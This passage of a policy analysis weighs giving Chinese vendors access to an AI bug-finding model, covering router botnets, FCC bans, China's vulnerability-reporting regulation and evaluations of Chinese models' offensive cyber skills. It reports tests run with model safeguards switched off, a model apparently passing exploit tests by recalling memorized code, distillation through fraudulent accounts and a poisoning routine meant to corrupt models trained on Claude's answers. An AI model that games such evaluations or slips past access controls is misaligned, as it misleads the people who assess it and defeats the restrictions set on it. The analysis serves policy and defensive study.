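The FBI and partner agencies say that hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, used the same login flaw, CVE-2023-50224, to compromise TP-Link routers. According to the Justice Department, they had been stealing login details for thousands of these routers worldwide since at least 2024. They then changed the routers' DNS settings. DNS turns a web address into the numerical address of a server, so whoever answers a router's DNS requests can control which servers its users reach. The GRU's servers automatically filtered the requests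 to find people of interest and sent some of them to imitations of services such as Outlook's web mail, which let the hackers collect passwords and emails.

In April 2026 the FBI, with a court's permission, sent commands to the hijacked routers in more than 23 US states. The commands reset the routers' DNS settings and blocked the GRU from regaining access. The operation covered only the American part of the network, and an owner can accidentally undo the fix with a factory reset.

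Someone whose router joins a botnet may not notice, so she has little reason to update it, while the damage falls on a law firm in another country. American organizations would therefore gain from patches to TP-Link routers in Brazil or Thailand. The Chinese-run botnet later spread to other brands, however. MITRE's *Quad7 Activity* notes a significant increase in hijacked routers from Asus, a Taiwanese company, and TP-Link's account adds the American brand Netgear, among others. Helping Chinese vendors alone would not fix those devices.

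### Why the patch doesn't arrive

Many older routers and cameras don't update themselves. The owner has to hear about the flaw, find out which hardware version they have, then download and install the right file. That is a lot of effort for a device that seems to work. TP-Link's account of the botnet lists two firmware versions, and the build number of one suggests it dates from March 2015.

Rebranding makes this exposure worse. Dozens of companies have sold Hikvision or Dahua cameras under their own names. A shopkeeper with a rebranded Hikvision camera won't realize that a Hikvision security advisory applies to it. The fix may reach him only if the reseller adapts it and passes it on, and some resellers no longer exist.

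Manufacturers also stop maintaining a model after a date called its end of support. By May 2026, all but one of the products that TP-Link listed as affected by CVE-2023-50224 had reached the end of their life, and support for the remaining one had ended in 2024. TP-Link still patched some of them, telling Tom's Hardware in *Russian state hackers are hijacking TP-Link and MicroTik routers* that it had done so for "select legacy models where technically feasible".

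An AI model could make such patches cheaper to write, which might persuade a vendor to support old devices for longer. But TP-Link attributes the missing patches to hardware limitations, the age of the platforms and a lack of units to test on. Better bug-finding can't fix hardware limitations such as too little memory. The FBI advises replacing these devices, and giving a vendor access to Mythos would do little to make them safer.

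### Mistakes and back doors

An *accidental flaw* is a programmer's mistake, which a vendor can be expected to fix once it knows about it. A *back door* is a way in that someone built on purpose. If the vendor planted it, or was ordered to, the vendor already knows about it and would learn nothing new by scanning its own code with AI.

There is strong public evidence of accidental flaws in Chinese devices. Watchful IP, who found the Hikvision flaw, wrote that it was definitely not a Chinese government back door, since nobody would build one like that. A British center examined Huawei's source code for years, and in 2019 its oversight board reported serious defects in how Huawei wrote software. The British security agency behind the center did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them.

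There is little public evidence of back doors. In 2020 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly get into mobile networks through the interfaces meant for police wiretaps. Huawei denied it, and the officials didn't publish technical proof. The case against TP-Link is mostly about who might control it. Experts told Krebs on Security that the proposed ban may have more to do with the company's ties to China than with specific technical threats. SlashGear's *TP-Link's Wi-Fi 8 Routers Just Hit Another Major Roadblock In The US* reports that TP-Link was founded in China and split in 2024 into a Chinese company and a Californian one, and that the Californian company says the two have no connection. Tom's Hardware's *FCC rebuffs TP-Link again as it attempts to sell Wi-Fi 8 gear* reports that a complaint sent to TP-Link in October 2026 by the Federal Communications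 Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator, alleged false or incorrect information about four router models and excess power in three of them, rather than back doors.

The hacking cases are consistent with this. The group that built the TP-Link botnet apparently worked from China, yet it broke in through ordinary bugs in old firmware, and only where owners had changed a default setting. Someone with a secret key from the manufacturer wouldn't need to do that. This is weak evidence, though, because a careful intelligence service would save a real back door for something more important than guessing passwords, and because a deliberate flaw can look exactly like a mistake.

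The absence of proof of spying code is not completely reassuring, and the vendor could still add some in a later update. AI-assisted patching would not prevent that, so people who worry mainly about it want the devices removed.

### Banning the devices

The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that the US government considers an unacceptable security risk. New models of listed equipment can't get the authorization they need for sale. Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and Dahua have been on the list since 2021. On March 23, 2026, the FCC added all foreign-produced consumer routers (*FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List*, 2026).

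Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Bans Import of New Foreign-Made Wi-Fi Routers* (2026) reports that a router counts as "foreign-produced" if any major stage of making it, including design and development, takes place abroad, so the rule also covers American brands like Netgear. Companies can apply for conditional approval if they disclose their corporate structure and supply chain and present a plan to manufacture in the United States. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology competition with China in the Biden administration, hoped the government would exempt companies from friendly countries and keep out TP-Link.

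That is roughly what has happened. By November 20, 2026, the government had granted 26 approvals, to companies including Netgear, Asus, Nokia and Amazon but not to TP-Link, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos sigue sin dejar vender los routers Wi-Fi 8 de TP-Link* (2026). The botnet had also targeted at least two of the approved brands, Asus and Netgear. Approval gives some information about a company's ownership and factories, but it doesn't make the firmware safe. TP-Link has offered to have its new routers assembled in Mississippi, but that alone wouldn't change who writes their software.

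The ban also doesn't affect the routers already in people's homes, and TP-Link can still sell the models the FCC authorized before March. Mondaq's *Firewall Up* notes that the FCC justified the listing by citing three Chinese hacking campaigns that exploited weaknesses in widely used routers and other network equipment. Those weaknesses remain until someone patches or replaces the devices.

The rule could have made patching illegal because it generally prohibits changes to authorized models on the list, and a firmware update is a change. The FCC therefore issued a waiver for critical updates, set to end on March 1, 2027, for consumer routers. In May 2026 it extended the waiver until at least January 1, 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers*. CE Pro's *FCC Extends Software Update Cutoff on Foreign-Made Routers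 Until 2029* (2026) says the extension followed meetings with industry representatives.

For now, banned routers can still legally get security updates, so finding their flaws is still useful. If the waiver allowing those updates expires while millions of the routers are in use, the ban will have made them more dangerous.

### Paying for replacement

Taking equipment out is expensive. A congressional committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying from them because the equipment was affordable and worked, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China. Congress eventually put about $5 billion into a "rip and replace" program. The first $1.9 billion fell far short of what the carriers needed, and Congress didn't add the remaining roughly $3 billion until December 2024. In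 the meantime, many carriers had to keep running the old equipment and needed patches for it from Huawei and ZTE.

European governments have restricted Chinese telecom equipment more slowly, and on different schedules. Britain ordered its carriers to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. In 2024, German carriers agreed with their government to remove Chinese components from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, and to replace the Chinese software that manages the antennas and other outer parts by the end of 2029. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a mandatory phase-out of high-risk suppliers across the EU.

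Home devices face much looser restrictions. TP-Link has opened preorders in Britain for its newest router, which it still can't sell in the United States. When the GRU's router hijacking became public, agencies from Germany, Italy, Poland and a dozen other countries joined the FBI and the NSA in warning owners and telling them how to protect themselves. European households with TP-Link routers still depend on the company for patches.

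Poorer countries would also struggle to replace whole phone networks. Rural carriers in the United States couldn't replace their Huawei equipment without federal money, so a carrier in Zambia is unlikely to manage it, and no government has offered to pay on a similar scale. A small shop in Vietnam that bought a Hikvision camera because it was cheap won't buy a more expensive one because of a warning from Washington. For these users, a fix from the manufacturer is often the only remedy, even if the manufacturer has to tell Beijing about the flaw first.

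## What happens to a flaw reported to a Chinese vendor

A Chinese company that learns of a flaw in its own product has two days to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The duty comes from the *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* (RMSV), which MIIT, the police ministry and China's internet regulator issued in July 2021. If Anthropic emails a camera maker in Hangzhou on a Monday, MIIT should know about the flaw by Wednesday, probably long before there is a patch. Under Anthropic's 90-day deadline, the Chinese state could know about the flaw for up to 88 days before the details are published, or up to 28 days under the 30-day deadline that starts in January.

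### What the regulation requires

The two-day duty is in Article 7 and applies whether the vendor finds the flaw itself or hears about it from someone else. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) lists the vendor's other duties, most of which a good vendor would carry out anyway. The vendor must check the flaw at once, work out how much harm it could do and fix it promptly. It must also tell customers how to protect themselves and, if the flaw is in someone else's component, tell the component's maker.

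When a Chinese vendor reports a flaw in its router's copy of Linux, MIIT also learns of a flaw in American products that use the same code. Whoever finds such a flaw would do better to let the Linux maintainers patch it before telling the vendor.

Article 9 bars researchers from publishing a flaw before the vendor has a fix, unless they and the vendor assess it together and the authorities agree. Researchers may not exaggerate the danger or release programs made to exploit the flaw, and during major national events they need police approval to publish. They also may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's vendor, so a researcher in Beijing can report an unpublished Windows flaw to Microsoft but not to CISA.

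Some English-language accounts overstate the regulation's scope. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, wrote that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. According to Duan and Xie's table, the regulation requires only vendors to do so and merely encourages other finders to report. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* summarizes Article 4 as a ban on collecting, selling or publishing information about flaws, but omits the word "illegally", which The Hacker News' *China Vulnerability Disclosure Program* (2021) includes when quoting Article 4. Without that word, Article 4 would outlaw the bug bounties that the same regulation encourages.

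The regulation lists four places where other people who find flaws can report them. One is the database of the China Information Security Assessment Center, which analysts identify as part of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. A researcher who follows the government's advice may be reporting directly to an intelligence agency.

A vendor that refuses to correct a violation, or whose violation has severe consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (very roughly $7,000 to $70,000). The person in charge can also be fined. The vendor's fine is trivial for a big company like Huawei, which has more to fear from an angry ministry.

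The text of the RMSV seems to have stayed the same since 2021. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, shows no event after the regulation took effect that September, and Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still list it among China's current rules. However, China amended the law behind it, the Cybersecurity Law, on October 28, 2025, according to JETRO's *中華人民共和国サイバーセキュリティ法* (2026), and raised some of the fines, so the 2021 amounts may be out of date. Rules that took effect in November 2025 require network operators to report serious incidents quickly, in some cases within an hour. Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026) also lists rules on cybersecurity labels from the three bodies that issued the RMSV, in force since July 1, 2026.

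### Foreign companies have to report too

The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* points out that the RMSV also covers international companies with operations in China. Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, all launch partners in Project Glasswing, do business there. On this reading, when one of them uses Mythos to find a flaw in a product it sells in China, it too has two days to tell MIIT. Excluding Chinese vendors from Glasswing would therefore not be enough to keep the program's findings from the Chinese government.

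It is unclear how many foreign companies comply. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) found a handful on a membership list for MIIT's database of flaws in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants. One foreign company said it was sending MIIT the flaws it had found in its own products, but received no reports in return of flaws that others had found in them. Reports to it from China had meanwhile fallen sharply.

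### Where the report goes

Cary and Del Rosso's Atlantic Council study is the most detailed public account of the Chinese system. A vendor's report goes to an MIIT platform called the NVDB, which has separate databases for general network products, industrial systems, connected vehicles, mobile apps and Chinese-made technology that the government uses. The platform does not publish flaws. Only Chinese nationals with a Chinese phone number can log in, and only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Beijing time.

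The RMSV requires MIIT to share the reports with the police ministry and CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response team. CNCERT/CC runs the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), which is supposed to help defenders. It sends information to partner organizations to build into security products.

One of those partners is the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau. Another is Beijing TopSec, a military contractor that Cary and Del Rosso link to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem. A third is a center at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies attack as well as defense. A vendor's report to an industry regulator can thus reach an intelligence agency through a system built for defenders.

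The MSS also runs the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD), which is separate from the similarly named CNVD. Its reports come from 151 private security companies. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for all the companies and got 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, including 141 critical ones. The real numbers could be higher, or lower if companies miss their quotas.

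| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Vendor reports to MIIT within two days | Text of the RMSV |
| MIIT shares with the police ministry and CNCERT/CC | Text of the RMSV |
| CNVD shares with partners, including an MSS office | CNVD's charter and partner lists; how much each partner sees, and how soon, is unknown |
| Private companies supply flaws to the MSS through CNNVD | CNNVD's membership rules |
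| The MSS passes flaws to hacking teams | Inference from publication delays and a few cases |

News coverage has tended to leave out the study's uncertainties. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* says the study "makes clear" that state-sponsored hackers get the information. Cary and Del Rosso do write that the MSS "almost certainly" evaluates the flaws it receives for offensive use, but this is their judgment about CNNVD. They could not confirm who can read all the reports in MIIT's platform.

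Cary and Del Rosso also found signs that some reports never reach the manufacturers who could fix the flaws. CNVD published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. If MIIT had told the manufacturers and they had released patches, CNVD should eventually have published the flaws. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the manufacturers weren't told. Slow patching could also explain part of the drop, since factories are reluctant to stop a production line for an update. Another possible reason is that researchers stopped reporting flaws once the new rules arrived.

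### Evidence that the state uses reported flaws

In its *Digital Defense Report 2022*, Microsoft wrote that Chinese state hackers had begun using more zero-days and that the RMSV was a likely reason. Microsoft is well placed to notice such an increase because it sees attacks on a huge number of computers. But it can't see inside MIIT's platform, and it didn't show that hackers had used a flaw after a vendor reported it there. The hackers may instead have become better at finding flaws, or Microsoft better at detecting their attacks. Cary and Del Rosso add that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

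In 2017 the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future found that the Chinese vulnerability database CNNVD took 13 days on average to publish a flaw, but consistently much longer for the most dangerous ones. Chinese hackers were exploiting one of these during the delay. A few months later, Recorded Future reported that CNNVD had changed the publication dates of 267 of the 268 entries that had stood out as unusually late, probably to hide the delays.

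The delays are good evidence that the MSS checks whether dangerous flaws are useful for spying. However, Recorded Future compared CNNVD with the US government's public database, so many of these flaws were already known abroad, and the delays mostly kept Chinese defenders from learning about them. The research also predates the RMSV by four years and doesn't cover flaws that vendors had to report.

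The Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, produced the most worrying case for anyone who wants to notify vendors. China had barred its researchers from contests abroad in 2017, and the head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 said that year that flaws are "important strategic resources" that should stay in China. In 2018 the contest's winner showed how to break into an iPhone. Apple received a report in the usual way, but according to The Strategist, someone used the attack for espionage from almost the moment of its discovery until Apple released a fix.

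MIIT suspended its partnership with Alibaba Cloud over the company's handling of the Log4j flaw. Alibaba Cloud didn't make Log4j, so on Duan and Xie's reading the regulation only encouraged it to tell the government, and telling the American foundation behind Log4j was legal. Cary and Del Rosso take the punishment as a sign that companies also have to report flaws they find in other people's code, though one could argue that Alibaba had a vendor's duty to report because its own products contained Log4j. The case concerns enforcement and doesn't show what the government would have done with an earlier warning.

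The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states as fact that the Ministry of State Security (MSS) exploits flaws submitted to the Chinese government. This is probably true of some flaws. But no one appears to have publicly traced a flaw from a vendor's mandatory report to a hack, which would be extremely hard for outsiders to do. Someone who notifies a Chinese vendor should assume that the MSS may see the report, and that there is a risk of unknown size that an attack will follow.

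### Microsoft's advance warnings

The closest precedent for sharing flaw information with Chinese companies is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Since 2008, Microsoft has given selected security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases the patches, and the companies use the time to update their antivirus programs and firewalls to recognize an attack. Otherwise they would have to start when the patch came out, at the same time as the attackers. Chinese companies belonged to the program because they protect many Windows users in China.

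Information shared through MAPP leaked at least once. In March 2012, attack code for a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch, and the researcher who had found the flaw recognized his own data in the code. Microsoft concluded that Hangzhou DPTech, a Chinese firewall maker, had broken its nondisclosure agreement, and expelled it from the program. In 2021, after hackers attacked large numbers of Exchange email servers before the patch was out, Microsoft investigated whether a MAPP member had leaked those flaws too. Press reports said Microsoft suspected Chinese members, but the company did not publicly confirm a leak.

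The program changed after attacks on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents inside an organization. At a contest in Berlin in May 2025, a Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated how to break into SharePoint. Microsoft released patches on July 8, but it later found that attempts to use the flaws had begun by July 7. The patches were also incomplete, and attackers found a way around them, so Microsoft issued emergency updates from July 20. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China for the attacks, and the Dutch company Eye Security counted more than 400 compromised systems.

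Dustin Childs, who works for the organization that runs the Berlin contest, said MAPP members had received information about the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7. He thought a leak from the program was the most likely explanation for attacks that began before the patch. The dates are consistent with a leak, but the attackers could have learned of the flaws another way. Everyone who followed the contest knew that SharePoint had a serious flaw, and a skilled team might have found it independently. ProPublica also reported that Microsoft engineers in China maintained SharePoint.

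Microsoft tightened the program without publicly settling the question. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Microsoft would stop giving *proof-of-concept code*, which demonstrates how an attack works, to members in countries where companies must report flaws to their governments, including China. Those members would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch.

This is a kind of country tier, but Microsoft based it on a legal duty rather than on whether Washington considers the country an adversary. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to require manufacturers to report, within 24 hours, flaws that attackers are already exploiting. A rule meant for China could therefore also apply to Germany, unless it distinguished between flaws under attack and flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

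MAPP is a strong precedent against giving Chinese companies early access to a model like Mythos. Its members received details of flaws in Microsoft's products, and a model that can examine anyone's code would give them details of many more. MAPP is much less relevant to notifying a vendor of flaws in its own products. Microsoft could make Chinese antivirus companies wait for the patch because Microsoft was writing it. Hikvision has to write the patches for its own cameras, so it needs to know about a flaw before a patch exists, and a vague description would make the job harder.

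### Chinese AI companies that find foreign flaws

The RMSV also applies when a Chinese company finds the flaw. When Z.ai's models found 2,436 flaws in open-source projects, many of the affected maintainers were outside China. The RMSV allows Z.ai to tell them, because they count as the product's vendor. As written, it does not allow Z.ai to send unpublished details to Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse, or to companies that only use the affected component, such as Cisco. An American company that wanted early warning would have to get it from the maintainers.

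On Duan and Xie's reading, Z.ai doesn't have to tell MIIT about flaws in code it neither makes nor uses in its products. After what happened to Alibaba, Z.ai's lawyers may well advise telling the ministry anyway. Some of Z.ai's partners may also have to report flaws, because a security company in CNNVD's top tier must give the MSS at least 35 a year. AI makes that quota very easy to meet. Z.ai's one announcement covered more flaws than CNNVD's rules require from all 151 member companies combined in a year.

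It isn't clear how the ban on publishing attack programs applies to an open-weight model that can write them. Duan and Xie describe the ban as covering tools "specifically for use in" harmful activities, which would probably exempt a general model. The ban would be more likely to cover a model trained mainly to write exploits.

Western maintainers who get a report from China would be wise to fix the flaw as quickly as if the Ministry of State Security had it too.

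### Russia

Russia has had a weaker system than China's. Since 2018, owners of critical infrastructure have had to report cyber incidents to a center run by the FSB, the domestic security service, but the requirement covers attacks rather than every newly found flaw. FSTEC, a separate agency under the Defense Ministry, keeps a public database of flaws. Recorded Future found in 2018 that the database contained only about a tenth of known vulnerabilities and that FSTEC was slow to add them.

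In July 2025 Russia's lower house of parliament, the State Duma, rejected a bill to legalize the work of "white hackers", who look for flaws so they can be fixed. Press reports later that year described a new draft that would require researchers to report flaws to the security services as well as to the vendor. In that respect, the draft was stricter than the text of the Chinese regulation, which imposes the duty only on vendors. The FSB could pressure a Russian maintainer of an open-source project with or without such a law, but a law would make reporting routine.

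### China's reasons and the American process

Chinese officials present the RMSV as a defensive measure. When MIIT published a draft in 2019, it said the rules were meant to carry out the Cybersecurity Law and strengthen the management of vulnerabilities, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019). China had reason to worry. In 2015 Qihoo 360 found flaws in 43.9 percent of more than two million websites, and the owners fixed just 4.7 percent after it notified them. The MSS said in 2019 that a single foreign hacking group had launched nearly 4,000 attacks on China, some of them during major political events. Qihoo 360 has also accused a group linked to the CIA of hacking Chinese agencies for 11 years.

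A central database could help China's defenders. Security companies that see reports early can block attacks before a patch exists, and Cary and Del Rosso concede that this would give China a significant defensive advantage over the American system. MIIT's mobile app database also has a team that helps companies repair their software. But defense alone doesn't explain why an office of the MSS is among the recipients. Collecting the reports in one place is also dangerous for China, because American spies presumably want to steal them. Katie Moussouris, a pioneer of bug bounties, warned in The Record that if the United States and its partners copied the rule, they would create a "treasure trove of unpatched bugs" for adversaries to steal.

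The United States doesn't generally require companies to tell the government about unpatched flaws in their products, but its agencies find and buy many. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, discusses an Atlantic Council report that recommends Washington strengthen its supply of exploits to compete with China. Recorded Future, in *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, thinks China probably has one of the world's largest stocks of exploits.

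American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the flaws they hold. The White House published the process's charter in November 2017, and Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017), in *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*, used the occasion to press other governments to take up the issue. Under the charter, an agency with a flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a board that includes the Departments of Homeland Security, Commerce and State as well as the CIA and the NSA. The board weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how valuable it is for intelligence. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review that decision every year.

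The charter favors disclosure, but outsiders can hardly check the results. A declassified report showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten it had previously withheld, but the report didn't include how many were still secret. The process also has exceptions, such as when a seller's contract forbids disclosure.

Keeping a flaw secret can do serious harm. The NSA kept quiet about a Windows flaw for years, until someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and published the tool online. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used that tool to lock computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many people hadn't installed it.

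China has published nothing comparable about how the MSS decides which flaws to keep. The American criteria are public, but they may not reassure a Chinese vendor much, since the American board has no seat for a representative of that vendor's customers. An American researcher who wants a flaw in a Hikvision camera fixed can avoid the American process by reporting it directly to Hikvision, which will then have two days to tell MIIT.

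## How much offensive capability access would add

The Chinese state can already look for flaws in foreign software using its own hackers and Chinese AI models. Letting a Chinese vendor use Mythos would add only what those hackers and models can't already do. How much that is depends on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Since July 2026 several teams have measured the gap, mostly by testing open-weight models, which hackers in Russia, Iran and North Korea can also download.

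### How far Chinese models trail

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It put the best Chinese open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the strongest closed models. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as taking apart a compiled program or attacking a website, with five tries at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also had models work their way through a simulated company network in 32 steps, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this test as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

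The simulated network has no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that does well there might still fail against a real bank. AISI also did not tune its setup for the Chinese models, which probably makes them look slightly weaker than they are. The Chinese models were much cheaper to run. One attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though the extra attempts wouldn't help much if the model kept getting stuck at the same step.

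AISI warned that its result didn't show whether Chinese models would match the big jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did not match it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), using ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and the top level is *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker hijack the target. Kimi K3 never reached that level, while the strongest American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3 did complete the simulated network once in ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have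 got less out of them. Users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards, as CAISI noted when it tested GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.3 followed in August and did much better. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of the model and concluded that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete attacks on its own. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the main figures. In 410 attempts on ExploitBench, apparently ten for each flaw, GLM-5.3 built 50 working exploits and Mythos Preview built 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder test of Anthropic's own, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, and GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed at all of those.

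Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In about a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, it found several in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on the victim's computer. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers and in the software of network-facing devices, code that is closer to what runs on a router.

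Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants governments to test such models, so it has some reason to stress the danger. But a US government evaluation, which CAISI published on September 17, came to a similar conclusion. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier on a combined score from several benchmarks. The American models in the comparison included some that only vetted users could get. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a larger gap for the same model, based on Epoch AI's index. The two estimates probably differ because they combine different tests.

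Many of these tests may overstate models' abilities because the models may have memorized the code being tested. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two tests by the security company Irregular. In the first, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular then planted flaws in open-source programs and had the model look for them. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code memorized in training. A model that has memorized the original program can presumably spot what someone has changed, but it can't do this with closed router firmware that wasn't in its training data. Irregular had observed the same behavior in American models, so Mythos may also be weaker on firmware than its scores suggest.

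GLM-5.3 roughly matched a model from April, a gap of four months, but American models improved a lot in that time. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The result of 20 out of 41 in the July test suggests that the best American models were already much better than Mythos Preview by then, although the two teams may have given the models different amounts of time. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 was well behind Mythos 5 at building attacks but slightly ahead at finding and confirming flaws. There seems to be no public comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. A Chinese vendor with access to either model would probably have a noticeably better tool than GLM-5.3, mainly for writing exploits, for perhaps half a year.

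### Resellers and copied answers

Many people in China use Claude even though Anthropic doesn't sell it there. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found resellers working openly on the shopping site Taobao, the code-sharing site GitHub and the messaging app Telegram. These "transfer stations" pass customers' requests to Claude and charge as little as a tenth of the official price. The Ministry of State Security has warned that such services may encrypt data poorly, keep it, or secretly substitute a different model. A hacker might not care much about these risks, but a router maker should, because it would be sending its source code to a stranger.

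Resellers can presumably offer only the ordinary models with their safeguards on. These models are already useful to attackers. The Chinese attacker in Lohn's testimony used about twenty AI models together, each for a different task. Admission to a restricted program would add a stronger model and fewer refusals.

Training on a model's answers could do more for China than resale, because the Chinese company gets a model that nobody in America can switch off. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond to a request for comment. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China write in a joint report that federal investigations found major Chinese developers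 collecting American models' outputs through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

It is hard to say how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from American models. Z.ai says every gain over GLM-5.2 came from *post-training*, the stage in which developers refine a model after its basic training on text. Z.ai could have made those gains by itself, but post-training is also where another model's answers would help most.

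People also disagree about how good a copy can get. In an April memo, the White House apparently argued that distilled models do well on public benchmarks without matching the original's real ability. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputes this with a private test of ten break-in scenarios based on flaws the testers found themselves, including one that let them take over accounts at a major American bank. GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, outperformed it. Ten scenarios is a small test, but if the result holds up, a Chinese laboratory that copied some of Mythos's answers could then improve on them, which somewhat increases the distillation risk of an unrestricted account.

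American law may not help much against distillation. Lohn told the commission that it is uncertain whether the practice breaks laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage. He also mentioned that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine meant to poison models trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic could presumably use something similar on a vendor it didn't trust, but if the vendor were honest, the tool would sometimes mislead it while it was trying to fix its cameras.

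### China's plans to keep its own tools at home

China has begun to worry about the same capabilities leaving the country. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had unveiled a draft ban in October on exporting AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets. The draft could also limit how "world-leading" language models are used abroad.

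Chinese developers are already limiting what they release. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that leaving attack material out of a model's training balances cost and effectiveness well, "but it's not perfect".

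Criminals already use Chinese models abroad. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, attackers used a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October.

An export ban would not stop China's security services from using the full versions at home. Western researchers can only test what Chinese companies release, so their results may soon reveal less about what Beijing has. If Kimi K3.1 Pro does badly on ExploitBench, the reason may only be that Moonshot removed the relevant skills from the public version. The measured gap of 4 to 7 months could then overstate how far behind the Chinese state is. Charles Li of TeamT5, a company that tracks hacking in Asia, told Bloomberg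 that Beijing increasingly sees these capabilities as "strategic assets".

American officials say several Chinese AI companies work with the military. The Commerce Department put Zhipu (Z.ai) on a trade blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernize China's armed forces, and Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The House committees' report has an annex on Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force, the part of the Chinese military that handles cyber operations. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the military act against American targets. Alibaba called the claims completely false. Little of the evidence is public. The dispute makes little difference for GLM-5.3, because anyone can download that model, including the Chinese military.

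### A hundred flaws in one camera

An example with invented numbers shows what a state could gain from flaw reports. American researchers scan a Chinese camera, find 100 flaws and report them all to the maker on the same day. One million of these cameras are in use outside China. The Chinese state already knew 20 of the flaws, and it learns of the other 80 two days later because the RMSV requires the maker to report them. On day 60 the maker releases a patch for all 100 flaws. The owners of 60 percent of the cameras install it at once, and the others never do.

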